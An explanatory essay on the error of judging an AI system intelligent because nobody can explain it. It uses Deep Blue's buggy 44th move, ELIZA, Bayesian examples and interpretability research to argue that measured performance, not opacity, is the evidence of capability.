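# Mistaking inscrutability for capability in judgments about AI systems

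## What it means to infer intelligence from a lack of explanation

People mistake inscrutability for capability when they conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must be highly intelligent because nobody can explain how it produces its results. The people who build today's AI systems often cannot explain in detail how those systems reach their answers, so there is nearly always an opportunity to make this error. Many of the systems are also highly capable, so the conclusion is often true, but it doesn't follow from the lack of explanation. People make the opposite error when they learn how a system works and therefore deny that it can do what it demonstrably does.

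### Deep Blue's 44th move

A well-known example comes from the six-game chess match that world champion Garry Kasparov began against IBM's computer Deep Blue in New York on May 3, 1997. By move 44 of the first game, Kasparov was clearly winning. Deep Blue then moved a rook to d1, which left it unable to resist further, and its operators resigned after Kasparov's reply. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built the machine, says that a bug made the program switch at the last second from a move that would have prolonged the game to a completely different one.

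Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine, gave the same account in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). The chess-programming forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* reproduces the relevant passages. According to Hsu, the search had settled on moving the rook to f5. The bug involved how the program handled its time limit, and the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn for nothing in a training game. A colleague fixed it that night.

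The move is famous because Kasparov supposedly mistook it for deep calculation. Nate Silver argued in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Kasparov could find no point in the move, so he took it as a sign that the machine had calculated a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quotes Silver as saying the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Silver also argued that Kasparov's impression of the machine hurt his play for the rest of the match.

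Kasparov rejects this. An aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on the later games. Collins's *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (2017) reports that Kasparov also denies it in his own book on the match, where he says that computers tend to make inexplicable moves in lost positions and that he took this for one of them. Campbell offered the psychological story only as a theory. Retellings have also muddled the facts. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) dates the repair to after game four, which contradicts Hsu's own text, and TIME attaches the bug to a different move, the one over which Kasparov suspected cheating. The bug is well attested, but the claim that Kasparov mistook it for deep calculation is a conjecture he denies, and the claim that it decided the match is speculation.

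Game two is better evidence that Kasparov overestimated the machine, because here Kasparov's own side concedes it. At moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue passed up a queen move that seemed to win material and played quietly instead, which left Kasparov with no counterplay. The grandmaster John Nunn, in 1997 notes that Friedel reprints, wondered whether very deep analysis or some subtle programming lay behind the choice. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened, and wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus). A few moves later, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square and gave Kasparov a chance to draw by checking it indefinitely. Kasparov resigned without seeing it. Collins explains that Kasparov wasn't looking for opportunities he thought a computer would have spotted. A draw would have given him half a point in a match that Deep Blue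 won by 3½ to 2½.

In the machine's log, the mysterious move 37 looks ordinary. Hyatt showed that the tempting queen move scored highest until the search reached its eleventh level. Its score then dropped from 55 to 32 (in hundredths of a pawn), and the quiet bishop move overtook it with a score of 37. Hyatt's own chess program made the same switch within half a minute on old hardware.

But Hyatt, an expert on chess programs, had also taken a malfunction in the first game as a possible sign of deep search, even though he was writing years later and under no pressure. Before checking Hsu's book, he had doubted that there was a bug at all. According to another participant in the thread, he had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one the program saw, which would have meant an incredibly deep search.

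### The inference and its three forms

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The system produced a certain result.
2. Nobody can explain how it produced that result.
3. A system that produces results nobody can explain is probably highly intelligent.
4. So this system is probably highly intelligent.

People seldom state the third premise, but the argument depends on it. Deep Blue's rook move satisfied the first two premises, at least that evening, but a fault in the timing code produced it. The argument is also easy to confuse with a much better one. A result that is impressive in itself, such as a correct solution to a hard problem, supports a high opinion of the system whether or not anyone can explain it. The evidence is then the solution, and the missing explanation adds little or nothing.

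"Nobody can explain it" covers several situations, and the inference takes a different form in each.

An observer may infer intelligence from an unexplained mechanism, when they don't know what goes on inside the system. The system may still behave in a perfectly regular way. For example, few people can explain how a program that reads nearly all handwritten postcodes correctly recognizes a clear "7", even though anyone can predict what it will output.

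People can infer intelligence from unpredictable behaviour, when a system does something they did not expect. But even a mechanism that people understand very well can be unpredictable. IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue's search, and a die is unpredictable even though there is nothing inside it to explain. Deep Blue's unexpected play troubled Kasparov in game two. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had laid a trap that computers always fell for, and Deep Blue played something else.

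People also infer intelligence from output that nobody can follow. The observer sees the whole result but cannot see its point, or cannot tell whether it is right. The output might be a very long proof, or a move with no visible purpose. The observer may be tempted to blame their own limits and assume that the output has a purpose too deep for them to see. The inference in Silver's version of the 44th move has this form.

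*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists opacity and unpredictability as separate features of AI systems, each of which makes it harder for an injured person to establish what caused the harm. The distinction also matters to someone assessing a system, because the remedies differ. More testing makes behaviour more predictable but may leave the mechanism no better understood. A full account of the mechanism, in turn, won't show whether a particular proof is valid.

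### Why builders cannot explain what they built

When an onlooker can't explain how a machine works, its builder usually can. Modern AI is an exception because of how people make it.

In conventional software, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues put it, a programmer writes the instructions for solving the problem. In machine learning, developers instead collect data that represent the problem and fit a mathematical model to them. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights.

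At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training changes them step by step. A program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and expresses the difference as a single number, the error. It then works out for every weight w how the error would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

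new w = old w − (step size) × (rate at which the error changes with w)

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. It writes by predicting one fragment, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a program can check.

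The builders of a neural network choose the arrangement of its units, the training data, the measure of error and the rule for updating the weights. They never write down how to translate a sentence or find a fault in a program. Whatever procedure the finished network follows for these tasks came from training, and it exists only as a very long list of numbers. Anyone with access can read every number, but researchers can only partly describe what the numbers do together in terms a person could follow. In 1950, Alan Turing wanted his discussion of thinking machines to include those whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had built them largely by experiment.

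### Secrecy, inexpertise and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. A company may keep the workings secret, to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the system. An observer may lack the training to read code. And a machine-learning system may reach its output in a way that doesn't match how people reason, which makes it hard to understand even for an expert who can see all of it. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a digit by its strokes and loops, but the network's inner units did not divide the task into such parts.

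Deep Blue was opaque to Kasparov for three reasons. IBM withheld the machine's logs until after it had retired the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Kasparov was a chess expert but had no expertise in the program. And nobody could retrace by hand a search that examined 200 million moves a second.

In many cases, the inference from opacity to intelligence fails because the opacity comes from secrecy or from the observer's lack of expertise, neither of which is a property of the system. A company can keep a mediocre product as secret as a brilliant one, and an observer who lacks expertise can often ask someone who has it. Complexity does belong to the system, so it is the only one of the three sources of opacity that could indicate intelligence, but it is weak evidence. A network with random weights has as many units and connections as the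 same network after training, and nobody could explain its output intuitively either, yet it can do nothing useful.

### Performance, capability and intelligence

Much of the inference's appeal comes from confusing performance, capability and intelligence. *Performance* is what a system did on one occasion or test. *Capability* is what it can reliably do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. *Intelligence* has no agreed definition, but people who infer it from a surprising result usually mean a general ability that would also show in many other tasks.

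Every move Deep Blue made against Kasparov, brilliant or bad, was a performance. Greengard, speaking to Foo, asked how anything could "play like God, then play like an idiot" within one game. This is puzzling only if a single move reveals the player's level. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, but the six games of 1997, taken together, are decent evidence that Deep Blue had the capability to play chess at about the world champion's level under tournament conditions, and no evidence that it could do anything else.

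Capability can be narrower than performance suggests, even within one task. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point to image-recognition systems that can fail when familiar objects appear in new lighting, from another angle or against a different background. A high score on ordinary photographs shows that a system performed well on those photographs, but not that it can recognise objects in general. Inferring that capability requires repeated trials under varied conditions, and inferring general intelligence requires trials on many kinds of task. The lack of an explanation for a system's performance is not a substitute for either set of trials.

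### Early statements of the problem

Computer scientists noticed the link between explanation and perceived intelligence almost as soon as there were computers. Turing closed the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". Turing wrote that when people judge whether something is intelligent, their "own state of mind and training" matter no less than what the thing is like. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan behind it, they are little tempted to imagine intelligence. One person could therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not.

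Turing's remark about a plan helps explain the reaction to Deep Blue's 44th move. Random behaviour alone does not impress people. The move could look deep because the machine had been playing strong chess, so observers had reason to expect a plan and looked for one.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly to read the passage. It may only be about psychology, describing how people's attributions of intelligence vary with what they know. On a stronger reading, intelligence itself depends partly on the observer's response, just as whether a joke is amusing depends partly on the audience. If the stronger reading is right, "Is it intelligent?" is a poor question to ask an assessor, since the answer may change when the assessor learns how the system works. What the system can reliably do does not change with the assessor's knowledge, which is a good reason to frame assessments in terms of capability.

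Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that "intelligence" denotes little more than "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once someone really understands its proof. He also warned against concluding that computers cannot think because we fail to find intelligence in any single part of a program, since the same feeling of mystery might fade if people ever understood themselves.

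ELIZA was a program that held typed conversations by spotting keywords and rearranging the user's own sentences, and some of its users credited it with understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper on ELIZA by observing that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked intelligent to the one for curios. Weizenbaum published the explanation of ELIZA so that this would happen to it.

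### The AI effect

It was fair to stop calling ELIZA intelligent once people understood how it worked. The tendency to treat every machine achievement this way is now called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in the field, and a popular saying, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

The AI effect reverses the inference from opacity, concluding that a system is not intelligent because anyone can explain its result, rather than that it is intelligent because nobody can. Both inferences assume that explanation and intelligence exclude each other. People made both about Deep Blue. During the match, its play suggested intuition or a hidden grandmaster. Afterwards, critics dismissed it as brute force, though the match score had not changed, and Greengard told Foo that it had turned out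 to be "a bit of a red herring" for artificial intelligence.

One reasonable objection is that learning how a system works should sometimes lower our opinion of it. ELIZA's keyword rules show that it could not have answered a factual question, however well the conversation had gone, and Deep Blue's design shows that its skill would not carry over to other tasks. In both cases the explanation corrects a guess about what the system would do in untested situations. It gives no reason to discount what the system had already done, so someone who says that Deep Blue "only" searched through moves still has to account for its beating the world champion.

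## How much evidence opacity gives about capability

"Nobody can explain how this system works" is a statement about what people know, not about what the system can do. Anyone who concludes from it that the system is highly capable is making an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of knowledge about something as grounds for a definite belief about it. The same lack of knowledge would equally support the conclusion that the system works badly.

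Some arguments of this kind are sound, though. If a plumber searches a whole house for a leak and finds nothing, that is good evidence there is no leak, because such a search would probably have found one. Similarly, failing to explain an AI system would be good evidence of capability if experts could usually explain incapable systems but not capable ones. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often incapable systems are also opaque.

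### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a new observation should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. An observation that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about the claim, however striking it is.

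Suppose that one system in five is capable of some task, and that 95% of the capable systems and 90% of the incapable ones are opaque. These numbers are invented, but a high figure for incapable systems is realistic when all the systems are neural networks, since training produces an unreadable list of weights whether or not it goes well. Out of 1,000 systems, 190 of the 200 capable ones and 720 of the 800 incapable ones are opaque. So 190 of the 910 opaque systems are capable, and learning only that a system is opaque raises the probability that it is capable from 20% to about 21%.

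Now suppose that 80% of capable systems and 10% of incapable systems pass a test. Then 160 capable and 80 incapable systems pass, so a system that passes has a 67% chance of being capable. The test's likelihood ratio is 8, compared with 1.06 for opacity. Learning that a system that passed is also opaque raises the probability only to about 68% (152 capable systems out of 224), assuming that opaque systems pass as often as equally capable transparent ones.

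Changing the numbers shows what would make opacity informative. Each row below starts from the same 20%.

| Capable systems that are opaque | Incapable systems that are opaque | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an opaque system is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |

Nearly all the change in the probability comes from the second column. If 90% of incapable systems are opaque, the probability is only about 22% even when every capable system is opaque too. Opacity is strong evidence of capability only when people can explain most of the systems that don't work. The last row could describe a market where sellers of poor products are more eager than others to keep the workings secret, so opacity counts slightly against a system.

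With the original numbers, transparency is more informative than opacity because it is rarer. Only 10 capable and 80 incapable systems are transparent, so learning that a system is transparent lowers the probability that it is capable from 20% to 11%. But anyone who understands a system can use the explanation itself to work out what the system can do, which is much better evidence than a statistic about transparent systems in general. The lower probability therefore doesn't justify dismissing systems that people understand.

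### The best case for the inference

The example's weak point is its 90% figure. It suits comparisons between trained networks, but the history of AI also includes many weak programs that people can explain completely. Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts expert systems, which engineers built from specialists' knowledge and could easily understand, with deep neural networks, which are "opaque to human understanding but extremely capable". The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are all learned networks, so opacity and capability are correlated across AI systems. Someone who knows only that people can fully explain one of two programs should therefore bet that the other is more capable.

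There is also experimental evidence for a link between opacity and capability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made its role easier to trace. The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance and counted the remaining connections. They considered a model more interpretable if fewer connections remained.

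In one set of experiments, making a model sparser without making it larger made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, which was the measure of capability. Because the experiments changed the models deliberately, this trade-off is better evidence than a comparison of existing systems. But making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. And when a sparse and an ordinary model predicted text about equally well, the sparse one needed roughly a sixteenth as many connections for a task. So two models can be about equally capable while one is far more opaque than the other.

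Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, and expect that they will probably never match the strongest systems. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still described it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Developers therefore have good reason to build opaque systems, but mainly because those systems need less computation to reach a given level of capability.

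Yampolskiy also argues from theory that explaining a decision resembles compressing a file without losing information, because a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so some things have no shorter exact description. A system limited to decisions it could explain would therefore sometimes have to pass over the best one.

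Even if this is right, it shows only that very capable systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain. Inferring capability from opacity requires the converse, that systems nobody can explain are very capable. Random data, the standard example of something that cannot be compressed, involves no intelligence.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

Many researchers believe that accuracy generally trades off against interpretability, and this belief makes opacity look like a sign of quality. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, says that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable.

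The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. A widely known graph of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, was not based on data and had no units on its axes. Rudin also doubted that such a graph would compare methods fairly, since it might set a 1984 decision-tree method against a 2018 neural network.

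Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors into account, and its formula is secret. Using data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
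- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Someone who took the secrecy and the 130 factors as signs of a more powerful method would have been wrong. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin also suspects that the difficulty of building interpretable models contributes to the belief that black boxes find subtle "hidden patterns" in data. That is close to inferring capability from opacity. Rudin argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, a well-designed interpretable model might find and use it too.

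Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns where each column (such as age or blood pressure) means something by itself. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable methods with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. The interpretable methods were all generalized additive models, which draw a separate curve for each variable's effect and add the effects up. The study's 68,500 runs showed no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

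In other results, interpretable models perform slightly worse than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900 on a measure of how often a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The paper treats this as some evidence against Rudin's view. The difference is real but far too small to justify assuming that an unexplained model is highly capable.

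Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models often do so well, and her explanation also shows the limits of the objection. When outcomes are partly random, as with arrests or equipment failures, no model can predict them perfectly, and many different models are about equally accurate. The larger this set of good models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Rudin saw this while predicting manhole fires in New York, where complex methods did no better than a simple statistical formula.

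Rudin accepts that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate image recognition and language, where outcomes contain little noise. Whether a photograph shows a chair, for example, is not random. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that even for images, researchers have made networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy. People can see some of these networks' intermediate steps but still can't follow the whole calculation. Nobody has a model that people fully understand and that performs as well as the language models behind today's most capable systems.

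So the objection shows that opaque models are not better as a general rule, but the best systems at tasks such as writing and programming are still opaque. That doesn't help anyone choose between two language models, since both are opaque.

### What opacity adds to a test result

Opacity and capability are correlated largely because they have the same cause. Training a large network on a lot of data can make it very capable, and also makes it hard to explain. Someone who knows nothing else about a system can treat its opacity as a rough clue that developers built it this way and that it may be capable. Once that person has measured its performance, its opacity adds almost no evidence about its capability.

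If a test measured capability perfectly, knowing that a system is opaque would add nothing. Real tests cover only some tasks, so it can still help to know what kind of system took them. A language model that passes a chess test can probably also write a letter, whereas a program like Deep Blue can't. But developers normally say what kind of system they have built, so nobody has to infer it from opacity.

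After a good test result, opacity can be a reason for caution. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was highly accurate on its test data, but it had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk, probably because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would therefore have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthma patient. Researchers noticed the problem because the model was interpretable and showed the effect of each variable. An opaque model with the same fault would have scored just as well, and the fault would have been much harder to find.

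### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A more sophisticated argument for inferring capability from opacity is that observers could predict the behavior of a system no cleverer than themselves, so their failure to predict it may show that the system is cleverer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained precisely what is right about this argument in several blog posts.

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, imagines playing Kasparov. If he could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he could play them himself and would be at least as good. So a stronger player's moves must be partly unpredictable to a weaker one. Yet Yudkowsky can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

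Yudkowsky then invents a second opponent, a computer that chooses its moves at random. In each position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move with those probabilities. If he gives a move a 2% chance, the computer plays it 2% of the time. On each turn, this opponent is exactly as unpredictable to him as Kasparov, but it keeps blundering and he easily beats it. He groans when Kasparov makes a move he thought unlikely, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed, but he is pleased when the random opponent makes the same move.

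Suppose Yudkowsky doesn't know whether he is playing Kasparov or the random opponent. By construction, he gives every move the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio of any move is 1, even if the move astonishes him. But a loss is evidence that he is playing Kasparov. If he expects to lose to Kasparov 99% of the time and to the random opponent 5% of the time (again invented figures), a loss has a likelihood ratio of about 20. By Bayes' rule, if he starts from even odds, one loss makes it about 95% probable that the opponent is Kasparov.

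Because the moves determine the result, a perfect reasoner who knew everything that followed from each move could not make identical forecasts of the moves and different forecasts of the result. Yudkowsky points out that he can do so only because he isn't such a reasoner. Human observers of AI systems aren't either, and the result gives them information that they cannot get from their surprise at each step.

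Whether a surprising move should make you expect to lose or to win depends on your opponent's record. Yudkowsky writes in the post that the more a superior player surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. Read alone, that line could seem to infer capability from opacity, but he already knows that the player is superior. One commenter observed that against a completely random opponent, each surprising move makes you more confident of winning. Deep Blue's rook move could look deep because of Deep Blue's record.

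### What a belief in intelligence predicts

*Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, argues that calling a player intelligent is a prediction about outcomes, even for someone who can't predict the player's moves. Someone who believes that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster expects Kasparov to win most games between them, and the belief is wrong if he doesn't. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict the arrival.

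Critics in the comments on the same post pointed out that unintelligent things can fit this description. Nobody can easily predict a ball's path through a pinball machine, but it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on and off at times that depend on the weather and how many people are in the room, yet the temperature is easy to predict. Someone replied to the pinball example that a planner would go uphill a little in order to go downhill a lot later, but water flowing under gravity never does.

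The reply works less well against the thermostat, which does choose its actions according to a goal. This is a serious problem for defining intelligence this way, but not for assessing capability. The thermostat's record shows that it can keep a room at a steady temperature, whether or not we call it intelligent. The commenter who raised the example made a similar point about Kasparov. We may know almost nothing about how he wins, but this is "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness", and his record shows that he can win.

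Yudkowsky's *Say Not "Complexity"* discusses a word that often hides this ignorance. He once asked a student how an AI might figure out a Rubik's Cube on its own, and the student suggested that it would need "complexity". Yudkowsky objected that the word did not "concentrate your probability mass", meaning that it made no outcome more likely than any other. A complex system might solve the cube or scramble it forever. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they didn't understand, because nobody mistakes that word for an explanation. An assessor can similarly write "mechanism unknown" instead of "too complex to understand".

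### When nobody can score the result

In all these examples, somebody can check the result. Chess has rules for who has won, and the passenger knows where the airport is. Many tasks that people now give to AI systems have no result that can be checked, at least not soon enough to be useful. Suppose a government asks a system for a thirty-year economic plan, and several of the plan's measures puzzle every economist who reads it. Either a brilliant planner or a faulty one might propose such measures. Nobody will know for decades how the plan turns out, and even then people will disagree about how the economy would have done without it.

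Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support trusting the plan. Under the argument, an observer can accept steps they don't understand only if they have good reason to expect a good outcome, and in chess that reason comes from earlier games with known results. The observer also has to know what the system is trying to achieve. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can't tell a clever short cut from a wrong turn, and can assume afterwards that wherever they ended up was the intended destination.

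People often judge human experts on questions like these, usually by relying on results from elsewhere, such as a record of shorter forecasts that came true. Someone assessing the plan could do the same. They could ask the system to predict inflation and employment over the next six months and score the predictions, or give it the data available in 1990 and compare its forecasts with what followed, provided that it hasn't already learned the answers in training. Neither test would show that the thirty-year plan is good, since a system that forecasts well over six months may still forecast badly over thirty years. But if the system did no better than a simple extrapolation of past figures, the assessor shouldn't give the plan's puzzling measures the benefit of the doubt.

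## Checking where an impression of intelligence comes from

A system can seem very intelligent even to someone who accepts that opacity is weak evidence of capability. The impression could come from something the system did well, from the observer's failure to explain or predict the system, or from meaning the observer read into its output. These can feel the same, so an assessor has to check which one produced the impression. ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, is a good first example because anyone can trace its replies word by word and see how much meaning its users must have added.

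### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. A *decomposition rule* is a pattern that splits a sentence into parts, and a *reassembly rule* is a template for building a reply from them. The largest list he had tried contained about 50 keywords.

Suppose the user types "You are very helpful", an example that Weizenbaum works through.

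1. The program looks up each word in its list, from left to right. The only keyword it finds is "you".
2. As it scans, it swaps the first and second person, so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".
3. It tries the first decomposition rule for "you", which fits only sentences containing "I remind you of". This one doesn't fit.
4. It tries another rule, which accepts any words, then "I are", then any words. This fits, and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
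5. It takes the first reassembly rule for that pattern, which is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The program then advances a counter, so that the next sentence of this form gets the next template. It returns to the first template only after using all the others. A user who repeated a remark could therefore get a different reply, and could easily mistake the variation for spontaneity.

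The most impressive line in Weizenbaum's published conversation comes at the end. The user, who has been talking about her father, types the single word "Bullies". The program responds with a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". When "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, ELIZA turned the sentence into a question or comment and stored it. It had done this when the user mentioned her boyfriend at the start of the session. "Bullies" contained no keyword, so the program printed something from the store. It looks as if ELIZA remembered the boyfriend and saw a connection to bullies, but the user supplied that connection.

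Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption is the speaker's own, and that the speaker then defends it by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning.

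### How well documented the ELIZA effect is

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer program with more understanding or feeling than it has. The program it is named after is well documented. Programmers recently got Weizenbaum's original ELIZA code running again, more than half a century after its last use. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), the code reproduced the conversation he published in 1966 except in two places.

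There is much less evidence about the users. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince that ELIZA (with its present script) is not human". He didn't say how many subjects there were, what they knew beforehand or how he had tried to convince them. He proposed proper experiments, including one in which the experimenter would tell people they were talking to a machine and find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reports that an outline of such experiments survives in Weizenbaum's papers but that he never carried them out.

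The best-known story comes from Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He wrote that short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His recollection of one incident doesn't establish what the secretary believed. She may have wanted privacy as people do when they write in a diary, without thinking that the program understood her. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam said in a 2019 interview that he had missed the woman's need for a way to express her feelings and had treated the episode as evidence of stupidity.

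Some independent support comes from researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital who used ELIZA to study communication. They complained that its plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer" (quoted by Shrager), so some people did rate its intelligence highly and others disagreed. But nobody measured how common or strong the effect was among ELIZA's first users. The secretary knew she was using a program, so if her case is an example of the effect, ignorance of that fact can't explain it.

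### Taking obscurity for depth

Weizenbaum described the inference from opacity to intelligence in 1962, four years before he published ELIZA. Shrager reprints the opening of his magazine article "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku by a simple strategy. Weizenbaum reported a suggestion from Minsky's talks that an activity will seem intelligent to an observer who can't understand how it produces its results. He concluded sarcastically that anyone who writes such a program is out to fool people, and can measure success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. Programs so complex that their own authors have lost track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's". Weizenbaum added that a program could reach this state through poor documentation and debugging, and Deep Blue came to play its 44th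 move in much the same way.

The ELIZA paper makes this point more carefully. Weizenbaum wrote that in ordinary conversation, a reply that is hard to interpret may lead to "an enhancement of the image of the partner", because the listener invents a more elaborate reason for it. But if the listener has to invent too many reasons, or the reasons contradict each other, the image may collapse, and the listener may decide that the partner wasn't so clever after all.

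The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber named the human version of this in "The Guru Effect" (2010), an essay about intellectuals whose followers think a text is profound because they have failed to grasp it. Readers who trust an author assume that a difficult passage is worth the effort. If they can't find a satisfactory meaning, their trust leads them to blame themselves rather than the author, and they take the difficulty as a sign of depth. Admirers also treat each other's admiration as evidence, so a reputation can grow without anyone having understood the text.

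Sperber's essay presents an argument, not an experiment. Deferring to an obscure author is also sometimes reasonable. A student who can't follow a textbook on quantum field theory is right to think the book probably isn't at fault, since many physicists have used its methods and checked the results. A guru's followers have only each other's respect for the guru as evidence. For an AI system, the equivalent check is a record on tasks where somebody knew the answer. Deep Blue had such a record in chess, but a chatbot with an impressive brand and no record on the task in question is closer to the guru.

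### From unpredictability to a mind

Experiments suggest that people see more of a mind in things they can't predict. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposes that an unpredictable thing makes people want to understand and control it, a wish psychologists call *effectance motivation*. People know a lot about human minds, so they can satisfy this wish by treating the thing as if it had one.

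The researchers first surveyed 49 students and found that those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second group of 63, the correlation between malfunctions and how much the computer seemed to have "beliefs and desires" was 0.34. These students were not inferring intelligence from good performance. But a survey can't show what caused the answers, so the researchers then varied predictability directly.

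In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Half the participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The other half read that Clocky would do one or the other and that they could not choose which. Each participant read about 15 gadgets whose behavior they could choose and 15 whose behavior they could not, and the two groups saw opposite versions of each gadget. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally.

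In another study, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers came in random order, regardless of the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got eight of one and two of the other. The visitors then rated the robot.

| Average rating | More predictable | Less predictable |
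|---|---|---|
| Gadgets: humanlike mind (1–7) | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Gadgets: efficiency (1–7) | 4.11 | 3.34 |
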